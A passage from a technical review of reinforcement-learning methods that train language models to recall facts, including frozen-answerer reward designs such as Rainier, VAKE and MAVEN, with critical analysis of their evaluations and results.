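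Judging errors may explain the results on some of these questions. The audit showed that the judge sometimes rejects right answers, especially from untrained models. If a model always worded a right answer in a way the judge rejected, it would score 0 out of 128, and training could then appear to correct the error just by changing the wording. Other corrections may be lucky guesses. The repair rates also leave out questions that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards.

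### Fewer attempts, mostly the same answers

The pass@k curves show how much training changed which answers the model can produce at all. On Natural Questions, a trained model often did as well with one or two samples as the original did with 16 or 32. The gap shrank as k increased, and the curves almost met at k = 256. The pattern was the same on TriviaQA and PopQA.

A user of the trained model therefore has less need to sample many answers and pick the right one. Yang and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly moves probability towards answers the model could already give. The curves are consistent with this, although the original model's score over 256 samples also includes some lucky guesses.

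Research on reasoning suggests the same. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026, a different Yang) compared 20 thinking models trained by reinforcement learning with their original versions on physics and mathematics problems. Problems that the originals had answered wrongly in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained models' scores on any of the four problem sets, after subtracting what the originals scored on problems that the trained models had answered wrongly in all eight. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% still counted as such after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

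Most of the improvement came from finishing before the token limit or from being right more often on problems the original model could sometimes solve. A one-phrase answer never reaches the token limit, so the gains in factual recall are more like the second kind.

### Learning from questions the model seems unable to answer

Yang and colleagues also tested which training questions matter most. They drew 128 samples from each original model for every training question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and grouped the questions by the number of right answers. They set aside questions with one or two right answers, since counts that small could be due to chance, and trained separate policies on equal numbers of questions from each remaining group. The table shows how much of the gain from the full training set was recovered, on average, by training on each group.

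| Right answers in 128 samples | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The policy learned more from the questions in the first row than from any other group, although they made up only about 18% of the full training data. This is surprising because a policy that never gives a right answer never gets a reward. Training on a mix of the first two groups produced the same gain as training on the full data.

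A right answer that failed to appear in 128 samples can still turn up during training. Take a fact that the policy states once in 1,000 attempts. The 128 samples will probably miss it, as the earlier calculation showed. Training draws five samples in each of eight passes, or 40 in all, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 4%.

That is small for any one question, but it adds up over many. If 1,800 questions (18% of a training set of 10,000) each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a right answer per attempt, 72,000 attempts would produce about 72 right answers. Each would usually be the only success in its group of five and so get a large advantage (+2), making the model more likely to produce it again on the next pass.

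Many of the answers are probably less rare than that. An answer with a 1% chance per sample has a 28% chance of never appearing in 128 samples, so it could easily be in this group and still appear during training.

Yang and colleagues report that the average reward on these questions began near zero and rose steadily. Directly reinforcing rare successes probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because each update changes an answer's probability only modestly and each question comes up only eight times. The policy also improved on test questions it had never trained on, so success on one training question presumably makes success on others more likely.

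The percentages recovered by the three groups add up to 184%, so the groups must teach much the same thing, and the 83% is not this group's share of the total gain. Even training on the easiest questions, which the model already answered correctly more than half the time, recovered almost a third of the gain. Some of what the policy learns may therefore be general, such as what kind of answer the judge accepts.

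The study also makes the failure on SimpleQA harder to explain. Yang and colleagues attribute it to sparse rewards, since the models got only about 4–5% of its questions right before training. If sampled answers were right about as often as greedy ones, each pass through the 2,000 training questions would still have produced 400 or more rewarded answers. Training worked on the hardest questions from the other sets, even though the models initially produced almost no rewarded answers to them.

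Policies trained on the other question sets, where rewards were plentiful, gained little on SimpleQA either. This suggests the simpler explanation, which Yang and colleagues also offer, that models of this size never stored most of these facts.

### Training the reasoning before the answer

Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions, with eight attempts at each, and let it reason before answering, as it does by default. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained models to reason and answer without a search engine, but only as a baseline for a system that searches.

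The reward depends only on the final answer. It is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the answer contains the reference answer along with other words, and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 if the policy omits the required answer tags. Training therefore reinforces reasoning that leads to the right answer more often, whether or not the statements in it are true.

Ma and Hewitt measured the results in two ways. The first was exact match. For the second, GPT-5-mini picked out the single answer the model had stated most confidently, and a program checked whether that answer contained the reference answer. The second measure doesn't penalize extra words, and it stops a model from earning credit by listing several guesses.

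| Question set | Exact match (%) | Extracted answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 → 63.6 | 60.1 → 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 → 18.2 | 30.7 → 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 → 17.0 | 25.5 → 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 → 3.3 | 3.5 → 4.1 |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 → 74.5 | – |

The gain on TriviaQA was 27.1 points by exact match but 9.9 points under scoring that depended less on wording. Much of the larger gain therefore comes from learning to give short answers in the expected form. HotpotQA's questions require combining facts. StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%. All the gains in the table were statistically significant except the 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA's extracted answers.

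Supervised training did worse here too. Ma and Hewitt fine-tuned the original model on 40,000 of its own successful attempts, including the thinking, and it scored 63.8% on TriviaQA and 31.5% on Natural Questions. When they fine-tuned it on bare answers, with a stock phrase in place of the thinking, it scored about 26% on TriviaQA, well below the 45.2% the original model scored when forced to skip its thinking.

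It isn't clear that the policy learned to reason better. Its thinking on TriviaQA grew only from 94 tokens to 107 on average. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore before settling on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" almost immediately. The trained model thought for longer on a question about the Manuel M. Torres Dam, but it guessed Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before reaching the right answer, Mexico.

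In many of the cases that training corrected, the right name came up earlier. Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, a summary of the work for its lab's website, argues that even when the model appears to guess, it may have recognized that it needs no further reasoning. That is possible, but the gain could also come from better direct recall of the kind Yang and colleagues found. Testing the trained model with its thinking switched off would help settle this. If most of the gain remained, reasoning would not be its main source.

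The model also improved on the MATH problems, from 80.9% to 83.9%, but not when it was prompted to think step by step. It is very unlikely to have learned mathematics from trivia questions, so the training must have had some effects beyond recall.

SSRL found that the form of the reasoning can matter. It compared Llama models trained to reason freely with Llama models trained to write search queries and then supply the results from memory. With free reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 39.2% exact matches on Natural Questions and 59.8% on TriviaQA. With the imitation search, it reached 48.0% and 62.6%. The 3-billion-parameter model also did better with the imitation search. This format makes the model write relevant facts before it answers, much as recitation prompts do.

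### Transfer to other question sets

TriviaQA is the only question set on which the two designs can be roughly compared, because both teams trained on its questions. Yang and colleagues' policies gained 6 to 11 points without thinking, and Ma and Hewitt's gained 9.9 points with it. Thinking already gave GPT-OSS-20B about 15 points before training, so training seems to add to the benefit of thinking rather than replace it. However, the models, graders and amounts of training differed, and nobody in these studies trained the same model both ways.

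Both designs also improve results on questions from datasets not used in training. When Yang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, again with no shared facts, accuracy rose for almost every pair that didn't involve SimpleQA. Ma and Hewitt trained their policy only on TriviaQA, and its gain on extracted answers was 9.9 points on TriviaQA, 4.2 on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA.

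Part of that drop may come from facts shared between TriviaQA's training and test questions, since Ma and Hewitt describe no filter for them. Yang and colleagues removed 4.5% of the TriviaQA test questions for such overlap after training on 10,000 others, and Ma and Hewitt trained their policy on close to 40,000, counting any repeats. The SSRL results also show transfer, as free-reasoning training on Natural Questions and HotpotQA raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's exact-match rate on TriviaQA to 59.8%, from 52.8% when the untrained model answered directly.

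One attempt to reproduce the transfer found very little of it. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Yang and colleagues' method as a baseline for its own method, training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with up to ten retrieved facts in each prompt, none of which contained the answer. Accuracy went from 28.7% to 28.5% on Natural Questions, from 51.6% to 52.0% on TriviaQA and from 18.0% to 18.3% on PopQA. With Qwen3-8B, the gains were about one percentage point.

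These conditions were much less favourable. Most of the training questions needed more than one fact, which is hard for a model that must answer immediately, and the policy gained only 2.6 points on HotpotQA itself, so it had little improvement to transfer. The policy may also have learned from the retrieved facts to look for clues in the prompt instead of recalling the answer.

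## Rewarding elicited facts by their effect on a frozen answerer

When a policy is rewarded for answering correctly, it is hard to tell which stored facts, if any, helped it. Training with a frozen answerer separates recalling facts from answering. The policy only writes facts, and its reward depends on how well the answerer does with them. This is generated-knowledge prompting with the fact-writing step trained. Because the answerer is frozen, any improvement in its answers has to come from what the policy writes.

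### Rainier

*Rainier* (Liu, Hallinan et al., 2022) introduced this design for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One riddle was what "causes bad breath and frightens blood-suckers", with options including tuna, iron and garlic. The frozen answerer got it wrong on its own. The policy, also called Rainier, generated "Garlic is a strong-smelling food", and the answerer then chose garlic.

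Training had two stages because the policy, a T5 model with 770 million parameters, could not generate useful statements at first. In the imitation stage, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model generated 20 statements for each training question, and the policy learned to produce similar ones. In the second stage, which used PPO, the policy generated a statement, and the frozen answerer scored the answer options with and without it. The answerer was UnifiedQA-large, which is about the same size as the policy. A penalty kept the policy close to the imitation model so that its statements stayed readable.

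The reward depends on how far the right answer is ahead of its closest rival. Let S(a) be the average log-probability that the answerer gives to the tokens of option a. (The printed formula has a stray minus sign, which would give the least likely option the highest score.) The margin is

m = S(right answer) − S(best wrong answer),

and the reward is

r = ½ [tanh(m with the statement) − tanh(m without it)].

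The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and is steepest around zero, where the answer switches between wrong and right. A statement that moves the margin from −1 to +1 turns a wrong answer into a right one and gets a reward of ½ (0.76 + 0.76) = 0.76. A statement that moves it from +1 to +3 shifts the margin just as far but gets only 0.12, because the answer was already right. A statement that turns a right answer into a wrong one gets a negative reward.

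Liu and colleagues compared this reward with four simpler ones. The table shows the answerer's average accuracy on five question sets used in training and on four new ones.

| Policy's training | Sets used in training | New sets |
|---|---|---|
| No statements supplied | 55.1 | 39.6 |
| Imitation only | 57.0 | 40.7 |
| Imitation, then the tanh reward | 60.4 | 41.5 |
| Imitation, then probability of the right answer | 59.1 | 40.6 |
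| Imitation, then change in that probability | 60.7 | 40.9 |
| Imitation, then change in S(right answer) | 58.3 | 39.9 |
| Imitation, then +1 or −1 only if the answer flips | 58.3 | 41.2 |

The tanh reward did best on the new sets by a small margin. Reinforcement learning with it scored 0.8 points higher than imitation alone, while two of the other rewards did slightly worse than imitation alone. Much of the benefit on new questions therefore came from copying GPT-3, and some of the facts in Rainier's statements may have come from GPT-3 too. This makes Rainier a weak test of whether a policy can draw out knowledge already in its own weights.

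The gain on familiar questions is also smaller than it appears in the table. Rainier trained on three more question sets that UnifiedQA had already learned from. On the five further tests from these sets, Rainier's statements lowered the answerer's accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 points. The full method's average gain across all ten tests is about 2 points rather than 5. GPT-3's statements were nearly as useful as Rainier's on the five familiar sets in the table and clearly more useful on the unfamiliar sets, where they raised accuracy to 45.0%.

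A policy might also learn phrases that influence only the answerer used in training. To check for this, Liu and colleagues gave Rainier's statements to three other sizes of UnifiedQA and a different model called Unicorn, none of which had been used in training. Accuracy rose for all four, including one four times Rainier's size.

Newer work on math problems found a much larger effect than Rainier's. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to write up to ten hints for a problem and rewarded it according to how well a frozen 32-billion-parameter model then did on that problem. They tested it on 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. Another 128 attempts solved 19.0% of these without hints and 39.2% with them. The hints also helped a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the policy had never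 trained with.

Because the researchers chose problems on which the unaided model fails, any method that makes it try different approaches has an advantage. They had found that the benefit of an earlier, untrained hint method disappeared once the unaided model could sample more freely. The 39.2% figure is more convincing because both sides of that comparison used the freer settings. Still, it only shows that hints help a model find solutions, which doesn't establish that they help it recall facts.

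### VAKE

Ying and colleagues applied the frozen answerer to factual questions in August 2026. In the first stage of their method, VAKE, the policy writes facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Denmark, capital, Copenhagen). A later stage trains the policy to answer without the triples.

For each question, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A program looks up the names in the question in a database of triples, which a language model has extracted from documents linked to the question set. It collects related triples up to two steps away.
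2. It deletes every triple that contains the reference answer and keeps at most ten of the rest. This retrieved context gives the policy clues but is not meant to be enough to answer from.
3. The policy reads the question and the retrieved triples, then writes triples of its own. It does this eight times.
4. The frozen answerer reads the question, the retrieved triples and one of these sets of inserted triples, and answers.
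5. The policy's reward is 0.6 × exact match + 0.4 × token F1, with a small bonus for correct formatting. Malformed output gets a penalty of −1.0.

In an invented example, the question is "What is the capital of Hamlet's country?" and the retrieved triples are (Hamlet, written by, Shakespeare) and (Hamlet, set in, Elsinore). The table shows four possible outputs of the policy and omits the formatting bonus. The last column is the GRPO advantage.

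| Inserted triples | Answerer's reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Hamlet, prince of, Denmark), (Denmark, capital, Copenhagen) | Copenhagen | 1.00 | +0.98 |
| (Hamlet, prince of, Norway), (Norway, capital, Copenhagen) | Copenhagen | 1.00 | +0.98 |
| (Elsinore, near, Copenhagen) | Copenhagen, Denmark | 0.27 | −0.68 |
| (Hamlet, prince of, Norway), (Norway, capital, Oslo) | Oslo | 0.00 | −1.28 |

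Training would make the top two outputs more likely and the bottom two less likely. The second output contains two false statements, while the only triple in the third is true.

Unlike Rainier's reward, VAKE's doesn't subtract how well the answerer does without the inserted triples. That looks like a flaw, since the policy can earn full reward on a question the answerer would have got right anyway. But under GRPO the subtraction would change nothing. Call the answerer's unaided score b. It depends only on the question and the retrieved triples, so it is the same for every output in the group, and

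(rᵢ − b) − mean(r − b) = rᵢ − mean(r).

The standard deviation doesn't change either, so every advantage is unchanged. If the answerer scored 0.27 unaided in the Hamlet example, the four rewards would become 0.73, 0.73, 0 and −0.27, and the last column of the table would stay the same. When the answerer is right no matter what the policy writes, every advantage is zero.

Subtracting the right answer's probability without the elicited fact can matter under PPO, which doesn't compare outputs within a group. In Rainier's comparison, rewarding the change in the right answer's probability beat rewarding the probability itself by 1.6 points on datasets seen in training and 0.3 points on unseen ones.

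#### Results with the triples inserted

Ying and colleagues trained and tested VAKE on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three sets of questions that require several facts. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were correct. Every method in the table had the same retrieved triples, and the figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three sets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
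|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 24.4 | 26.4 |
| Direct answer after ordinary GRPO | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| RECITE prompt | 28.2 | 30.9 |
| Self-Ask prompt | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| VAKE's inserted triples, frozen answerer | 31.3 | 33.2 |

The inserted triples raised accuracy by about 7 points over direct answers. Self-Ask, which needs no training, achieved around two-thirds of that gain, so the fairest measure of what this kind of training adds is the remaining 2.2 to 2.4 points.

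The triple format alone barely improves accuracy. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen2.5-7B got 27.2% of questions right when it answered directly and 27.6% when an untrained policy inserted the triples. It got 33.1% right with a trained policy, which shows that training taught the policy to write triples that help the answerer.

### Rewards based on likelihood

VAKE's reward is zero whenever the answerer gives an unrelated answer, even if the inserted triples made the right answer far more likely. A reward based on probabilities would reflect that improvement. VeriFree and JEPO use the policy's own probabilities, which shift as the policy learns. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) instead uses probabilities from a frozen 4-billion-parameter model.

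MAVEN's policy doesn't recall facts. It reads a long text of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and selects passages from it, so the supplied evidence comes from a source and not from the weights. The scoring would work for elicited facts too. For a set of evidence E, the frozen model computes

ℓ(E) = −(average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens, given the question and E).

The value of the evidence is the share of this loss that it removes:

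V(E) = [ℓ(no evidence) − ℓ(E)] / ℓ(no evidence).

The published version adds a tiny constant to the denominator. Suppose the answer is a single token with a probability of 2% without evidence and 50% with it. The loss falls from 3.91 to 0.69, so V is 0.82. Evidence that lowered the probability to 1% would give a V of −0.18.

The policy can add a passage to its selection, drop one, or link two and explain how they fit together. Rewarding each addition only by the immediate rise in V would undervalue passages that help only in combination. In the Hamlet example, a passage about Denmark's capital may barely raise V until the selection also includes the fact that Hamlet was a prince of Denmark. Gao and Marttinen therefore give 60% of the weight to the immediate rise and 40% to how much V would fall if the passage were missing from the final selection. The reward for dropping a passage is the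 resulting change in V, which may be negative.

For a link between passages i and j, the reward is the extra value they have together:

V(E) − V(E without i) − V(E without j) + V(E without both),

or zero if that is negative. If V is 0.8 with both passages, 0.1 with either one alone and 0 with neither, the link earns 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.6. The policy also earns a separate reward if its final answer contains the reference answer. Here the starting value does matter, unlike in VAKE, because different additions start from different selections.

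On LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, Qwen2.5-14B scored 38.0% before training and 38.8% after training with a reward for the final answer only. Training that also rewarded selecting the passages marked as relevant in the training data raised the score to at most 40.3%. MAVEN reached 43.5%, and it beat the best alternative by a similar margin on the two other models tested.

The frozen model's own knowledge could distort these rewards, because evidence adds little when the model can already answer correctly without it. Gao and Marttinen tried scoring the right answer only against a few similar wrong ones and an option to abstain. This raised the result slightly, from 43.5% to 44.1%. Replacing the frozen model with one from another Qwen generation made almost no difference.

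These results may not carry over to elicited facts. The closest reward in Rainier's comparison, the change in S(right answer), was the worst of the five on new questions. It leaves out the wrong answers, so it can reward a statement that makes the right answer more likely but a wrong one even more likely. MAVEN's policy also has to quote from a real text, while a policy that writes from memory can make things up.

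### Useful statements that are false

A policy trained with a frozen answerer receives the same reward for a false statement as for a true one if the answerer then gives the right answer. In the Hamlet example, the false statement that Copenhagen is in Norway did not lower the policy's reward.

Liu and colleagues asked three experts to judge Rainier's statements for up to 100 questions from each of eight sets. The experts did not know how each statement had affected the answerer. They judged 64% of the statements correct and 25% false, and could not settle the remaining 11%. They considered 58% helpful for answering the question and 24% harmful.

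The sample included 420 statements that had corrected the answerer and 246 that had misled it. These make up at least five-sixths of the sample, so the percentages mostly describe statements that changed an answer and may not hold for the rest. The experts considered 84% of the 420 corrections helpful, so most of them helped for a reason a person could recognize. The other corrections, about 67, led to the right answer without seeming helpful to the experts.

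One riddle describes a tasty fruit that "you can also find" in a calendar. The answer is "date", and Rainier generated "The fruit of the year is the date." This is close to meaningless as a fact about the world, but it puts the right word in the answerer's prompt.

If false statements do harm overall, removing them should raise accuracy. In *Vera*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to estimate whether a statement about everyday matters is plausible, and used it to discard doubtful ones. UnifiedQA-large averaged 60.5% without any statements, 61.8% with Rainier's statements, and 64.9% with Rainier's statements after filtering. With statements from GPT-3, filtering increased the gain from 7.0 to 10.2 points.

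This suggests that a reward for usefulness alone leaves many harmful statements in place, and that checking for truth would help. But when a statement contains one of the answer options, the Vera filter may keep it because that option is the right answer, which would raise accuracy even if truth in general made no difference. Vera's developers trained it on statements made by joining questions from 19 question sets to their right and wrong answers, and it answers questions from those sets with 85.5% accuracy, far better than UnifiedQA.

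A reward could account for both usefulness and truth, for instance by combining the answerer's score with a sentence-level check like CorVer's, but preferably more accurate.

### Writing the answer into the evidence

The easiest way to help the answerer is to tell it the answer. Three of the four outputs in the Hamlet example contain "Copenhagen". VAKE deletes the reference answer from retrieved triples, but Ying and colleagues don't describe doing the same for inserted triples.

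In a test of recall, a policy that writes the answer in one of its triples isn't necessarily cheating. The policy is never given the reference answer, so it can write "Copenhagen" only if it recalls the name or guesses it. If it recalls the name, the method has elicited a fact from the weights. But the policy has then answered the question itself, and the frozen answerer has only copied the answer. The reward becomes nearly the same as an ordinary reward for correct answers, and it likewise reinforces lucky guesses. It no longer measures whether related facts help a model reach an answer it could not state directly.

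*Crystal* (Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how common this is. Crystal, Rainier's successor, uses the same kind of tanh reward, but a single model both writes the statements and answers the questions. Three experts examined 100 of its statements and found that 34% supported the model's answer as part of a real line of reasoning, while 19% merely restated the question with the predicted answer filled in. Most of the rest were on topic but supported no particular answer.

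Crystal is an imperfect guide to VAKE because its answering side keeps learning during training. This also makes its results harder to interpret, since the model may improve by writing better statements or by using them better. Adding the reinforcement learning stage raised its accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.6 points.

Testing the statements on other answerers, as was done for Rainier, doesn't reveal the problem, because any competent model can copy an answer from its prompt. For a riddle asking who killed a man in a shop, Rainier's policy generated "The doctor is the one who killed the man", which would lead almost any answerer to choose "doctor".

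Outside factual recall, researchers have treated such statements as cheating and penalized them. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, trained a policy called ReQueR to reword reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics, so that frozen models could solve them more easily. A policy that works out the answer and puts it in the new wording has not helped the other model to reason. ReQueR's reward is therefore

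r = (1 if the frozen model is right, otherwise 0) − λ × (1 if the leak test is positive, otherwise 0),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The leak test uses perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss ℓ in MAVEN's formula. It is positive if

perplexity of the answer given the original problem / perplexity given the new wording

exceeds a threshold. In other words, the policy pays a penalty if its wording makes the right answer too predictable.

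That ratio equals the exponential of ℓ(original) − ℓ(reworded), and MAVEN's V rises with the same kind of difference, so ReQueR penalizes large values of essentially the same quantity that MAVEN rewards. Each choice suits its purpose, because a good passage should make the answer predictable and a good rewording of a mathematics problem should not give the answer away. But neither is quite right for elicited facts. The triple (Hamlet, prince of, Denmark) makes "Copenhagen" much more predictable without containing it, so ReQueR could penalize the policy for exactly the kind of fact that VAKE is meant to elicit.

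A simpler check would be to delete every inserted triple that contains the reference answer and measure how much of the gain remains. Gekhman and colleagues removed such facts from those Gemini wrote while thinking, and the benefit shrank but did not disappear. Some of VAKE's gain might also remain, though many of its questions would lose the last fact in the chain needed to answer them.

### Whether the triples come from the weights

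Ying and colleagues argue that VAKE's policy draws on its own stored knowledge and doesn't just rephrase the retrieved triples. To test this, they had GPT-4o label the source of each inserted triple on 2WikiMultihopQA. A triple counted as coming from the context if it could be derived from the retrieved ones, and from the policy's parameters otherwise. The table shows the share of inserted triples labeled as coming from the parameters for six models, each with its own trained policy.

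| Model | Labelled as coming from the weights |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.3% |

These figures show that the policies rarely copy, but not that they recall facts. GPT-4o had only two labels to choose from, and neither depends on whether the triple is true. An invented triple such as (Norway, capital, Copenhagen) can't be derived from the context, so it would count as coming from the weights. The design also raises the percentages, because the program has removed the answer from the retrieved triples and the policy can't copy a triple that contains it.

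The smallest model shows the problem most clearly. It had the second-highest share, at 95.0%, but Ying and colleagues found accuracy gains only in the other five models. They suggest that its limited capacity and the longer input may have made its triples worse. If so, the measure gave a near-perfect score to triples that were of little use. Qwen3-8B had the lowest share but a clear gain in accuracy.

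A further test comes closer to measuring stored knowledge. Ying and colleagues took the triples that the 7-billion-parameter policy had inserted and kept only those that were factually correct and not derivable from the context. They then hid the subject, the relation or the object and asked several models to fill the gap. For (Denmark, capital, Copenhagen), a model might see (Denmark, capital, ___) or (___, capital, Copenhagen). The untrained models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, usually filled in the subject or the relation correctly but gave the right object less than 27% of the time. The trained policy gave the right object 35.2% of the time.

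Ying and colleagues conclude that the models already stored much of this knowledge before training, and that training made it easier to reach. The results for subjects support the first conclusion, because a model needs some knowledge of the link between Denmark and Copenhagen to get from "capital" and "Copenhagen" to "Denmark". It can often guess the relation from the two names alone. This resembles the WikiProfile finding that a model can often state a fact in one direction but not in the other.

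The policy's lead on objects is weaker evidence because the test uses triples that the policy wrote itself. It would have an advantage on these triples even if training had only changed which facts it prefers to mention. A fair comparison would include true triples written by the untrained model or taken from a database.

The low scores for objects are also hard to interpret because many relations have several correct objects. If a director has made ten films, a model that names a different film from the one in the triple fails to reproduce it. This may be why even the 72-billion-parameter model scored so low. The policy failed to reproduce nearly two-thirds of the objects in triples it had written earlier, so at least some of these failures probably come from the test rather than from missing knowledge.

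The test also doesn't measure how many of the inserted triples are true, since it leaves out the false ones. To find out whether training recovers stored facts, researchers could check whether the original model already encoded each true triple that helped the answerer, using lead-in text as in WikiProfile. They could also replace the true triples with false ones that contain the same answer. If the answerer did just as well, its success would depend on seeing the answer and not on the facts around it.

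## Whether the gains remain when the evidence is removed

A frozen answerer gets more questions right when it is given triples written by VAKE's policy. Training may have made the underlying facts easier for the policy to recall, in which case the policy should also answer better without writing triples first. If training only taught the policy to write useful triples, the gain should disappear when they are removed.

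### What each experiment takes away

VAKE's prompts contain both elicited facts and retrieved context. Removing the elicited facts shows whether the policy can answer without writing related facts, and removing the retrieved context shows whether it needs outside clues. A test of direct recall has to remove both and also rule out written reasoning, because a model can state the same facts there.

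| Test | Facts the model writes | Retrieved context |
|---|---|---|
| VAKE's policy answers directly | Removed | Present |
| VAKE's policy reasons, then answers | Triples removed, reasoning allowed | Present |
| VAKE's "closed-book" test | Present | Removed |
| Crystal | Present | Never used |
| Ma and Hewitt | Present, as reasoning | Never used |
| Yang and colleagues | Never used | Never used |

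Yang and colleagues' policies improved on three of four question sets with neither kind of evidence, so training can improve direct recall. But these policies never had evidence, so the result doesn't show whether gains from training with evidence remain after the evidence is removed.

### Answering without the policy's triples

After VAKE's fact-writing stage, Ying and colleagues had the trained Qwen2.5-7B policy answer from the question and the retrieved triples, without writing any triples of its own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

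| Who answers | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, directly | 27.2 | 32.7 | 13.4 |
| Trained policy, directly | 28.5 | 37.2 | 16.4 |
| Frozen answerer, with the policy's triples | 33.1 | 40.9 | 20.0 |

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, define a measure that fits this comparison. Their consolidation rate is the share of a context's benefit that a model keeps after training, once the context is gone:

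consolidation rate = (trained without context − untrained without context) / (untrained with context − untrained without context).

Here the context is the policy's set of triples. The rate is (28.5 − 27.2) / (33.1 − 27.2) = 22% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 55% on HotpotQA and 45% on MuSiQue.

The frozen answerer is the untrained model again once the triples are removed, so the percentages describe a change in the policy's own weights. The policy improved even though training never rewarded it for answering. But if many of its triples contained the answer, learning to write them was close to learning to answer.

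The gains are also small given the number of test questions. Ying and colleagues' MuSiQue scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions, and the scores on the other two sets suggest about 1,000 each. With that many questions, two scores could differ by up to about 4 points by chance, or somewhat less when both models answer the same questions. The 4.5-point gain on HotpotQA is probably not due to chance, but the 1.3-point gain on 2WikiMultihopQA could easily be.

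On the same test, ordinary GRPO, which rewards the policy for its own answers, averaged 28.0%, compared with 27.4% for the fact-writing policy. It scored 32.5% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 35.4% on HotpotQA and 16.2% on MuSiQue. Without the triples, then, training a model to write facts has no clear advantage over training it to answer.

### The answering stage

VAKE's later stage trains the fact-writing policy to answer the question itself, without a frozen answerer. The policy receives the same question and retrieved triples as before, then writes its reasoning and an answer. The reward combines exact match and token F1 in the same proportions as before, and a small format term now applies to the layout of the reasoning. In the Hamlet example, the policy might write that Hamlet was a prince of Denmark, whose capital is Copenhagen, and then answer "Copenhagen".

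The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on the three question sets. All the methods had the retrieved triples and allowed reasoning.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.0 | 26.1 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 27.1 | 32.3 |
| VAKE, both stages | 33.1 | 34.5 |
| VAKE, both stages, with its own triples inserted | 33.2 | 34.9 |

After both training stages, removing the inserted triples had almost no effect on the average score, though Qwen3-8B fell from 23.8% to 20.6% on MuSiQue. Ying and colleagues conclude that the policy's ability to elicit facts has transferred to its reasoning. That may be right, but the reasoning can contain the same facts as the triples, so the policy may still depend on stating them before it answers. Having the fully trained policy answer directly, without reasoning, would test this, but they report no such result.

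VAKE beats ordinary GRPO by 6.0 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 on Qwen3-8B according to the scores in the table, though Ying and colleagues give 6.1 and 2.6 in the text. The comparison may not be fair. They state that the Qwen2.5-7B baseline had the same reinforcement learning budget, but its scores on all three sets are identical to those of VAKE without the fact-writing stage, so both sets of scores probably come from a single training run. Each run lasts about 500 steps, so VAKE would have had about 1,000 steps and the baseline 500, unless the baseline trained for longer than a normal stage.

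Twice as many steps might not have helped the baseline much, because with reasoning it scored 31.9% on HotpotQA, slightly below the untrained model's 33.2%. This low score could also mean the baseline was poorly tuned, in which case VAKE's lead is weaker evidence for the value of writing facts.

### Answering without the retrieved triples

Ying and colleagues also varied the outside information on 2WikiMultihopQA. Every model in this test, including the untrained one, wrote triples before the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

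| Outside information | Untrained | After fact-writing stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 30.0 | 30.1 |
| Retrieved triples | 27.6 | 33.1 | 36.2 |
| Retrieved triples and documents | 30.7 | 41.3 | 46.6 |

Ying and colleagues call the top row "closed-book", but the model's own triples are still in the prompt when it answers. The fact-writing stage added 5.8 points in this row, which has no retrieved context, and 5.5 points with retrieved triples. The gain was no smaller without retrieved triples, even though the policy always had them during training. This is the best evidence in the study that the policy draws on its own weights.

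The answering stage, by contrast, added only 0.1 points with no outside information, 3.1 with retrieved triples and 5.3 with both triples and documents. The final column probably includes written reasoning too, since its 36.2% matches the score Ying and colleagues give elsewhere for triples plus reasoning. The answering stage seems to have taught the model to use outside text better, which is a different skill from recall. The documents may also contain the answer, so the bottom row partly measures reading comprehension.

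One reason may be that the retrieved triples were always in the prompt during training. In *SE-Bench*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested what a model retains after training with a text in its prompt. They renamed 268 functions in the NumPy programming library with meaningless words, such as "kocito" for "mean", and rewrote the manual to match. Qwen3-8B solved simple exercises with the manual in its prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its correct solutions. When they left the manual in the prompt during fine-tuning, the model later solved none of the test exercises without it. When they removed the manual during fine-tuning, the model solved 39.6% of the test exercises that needed a single function.

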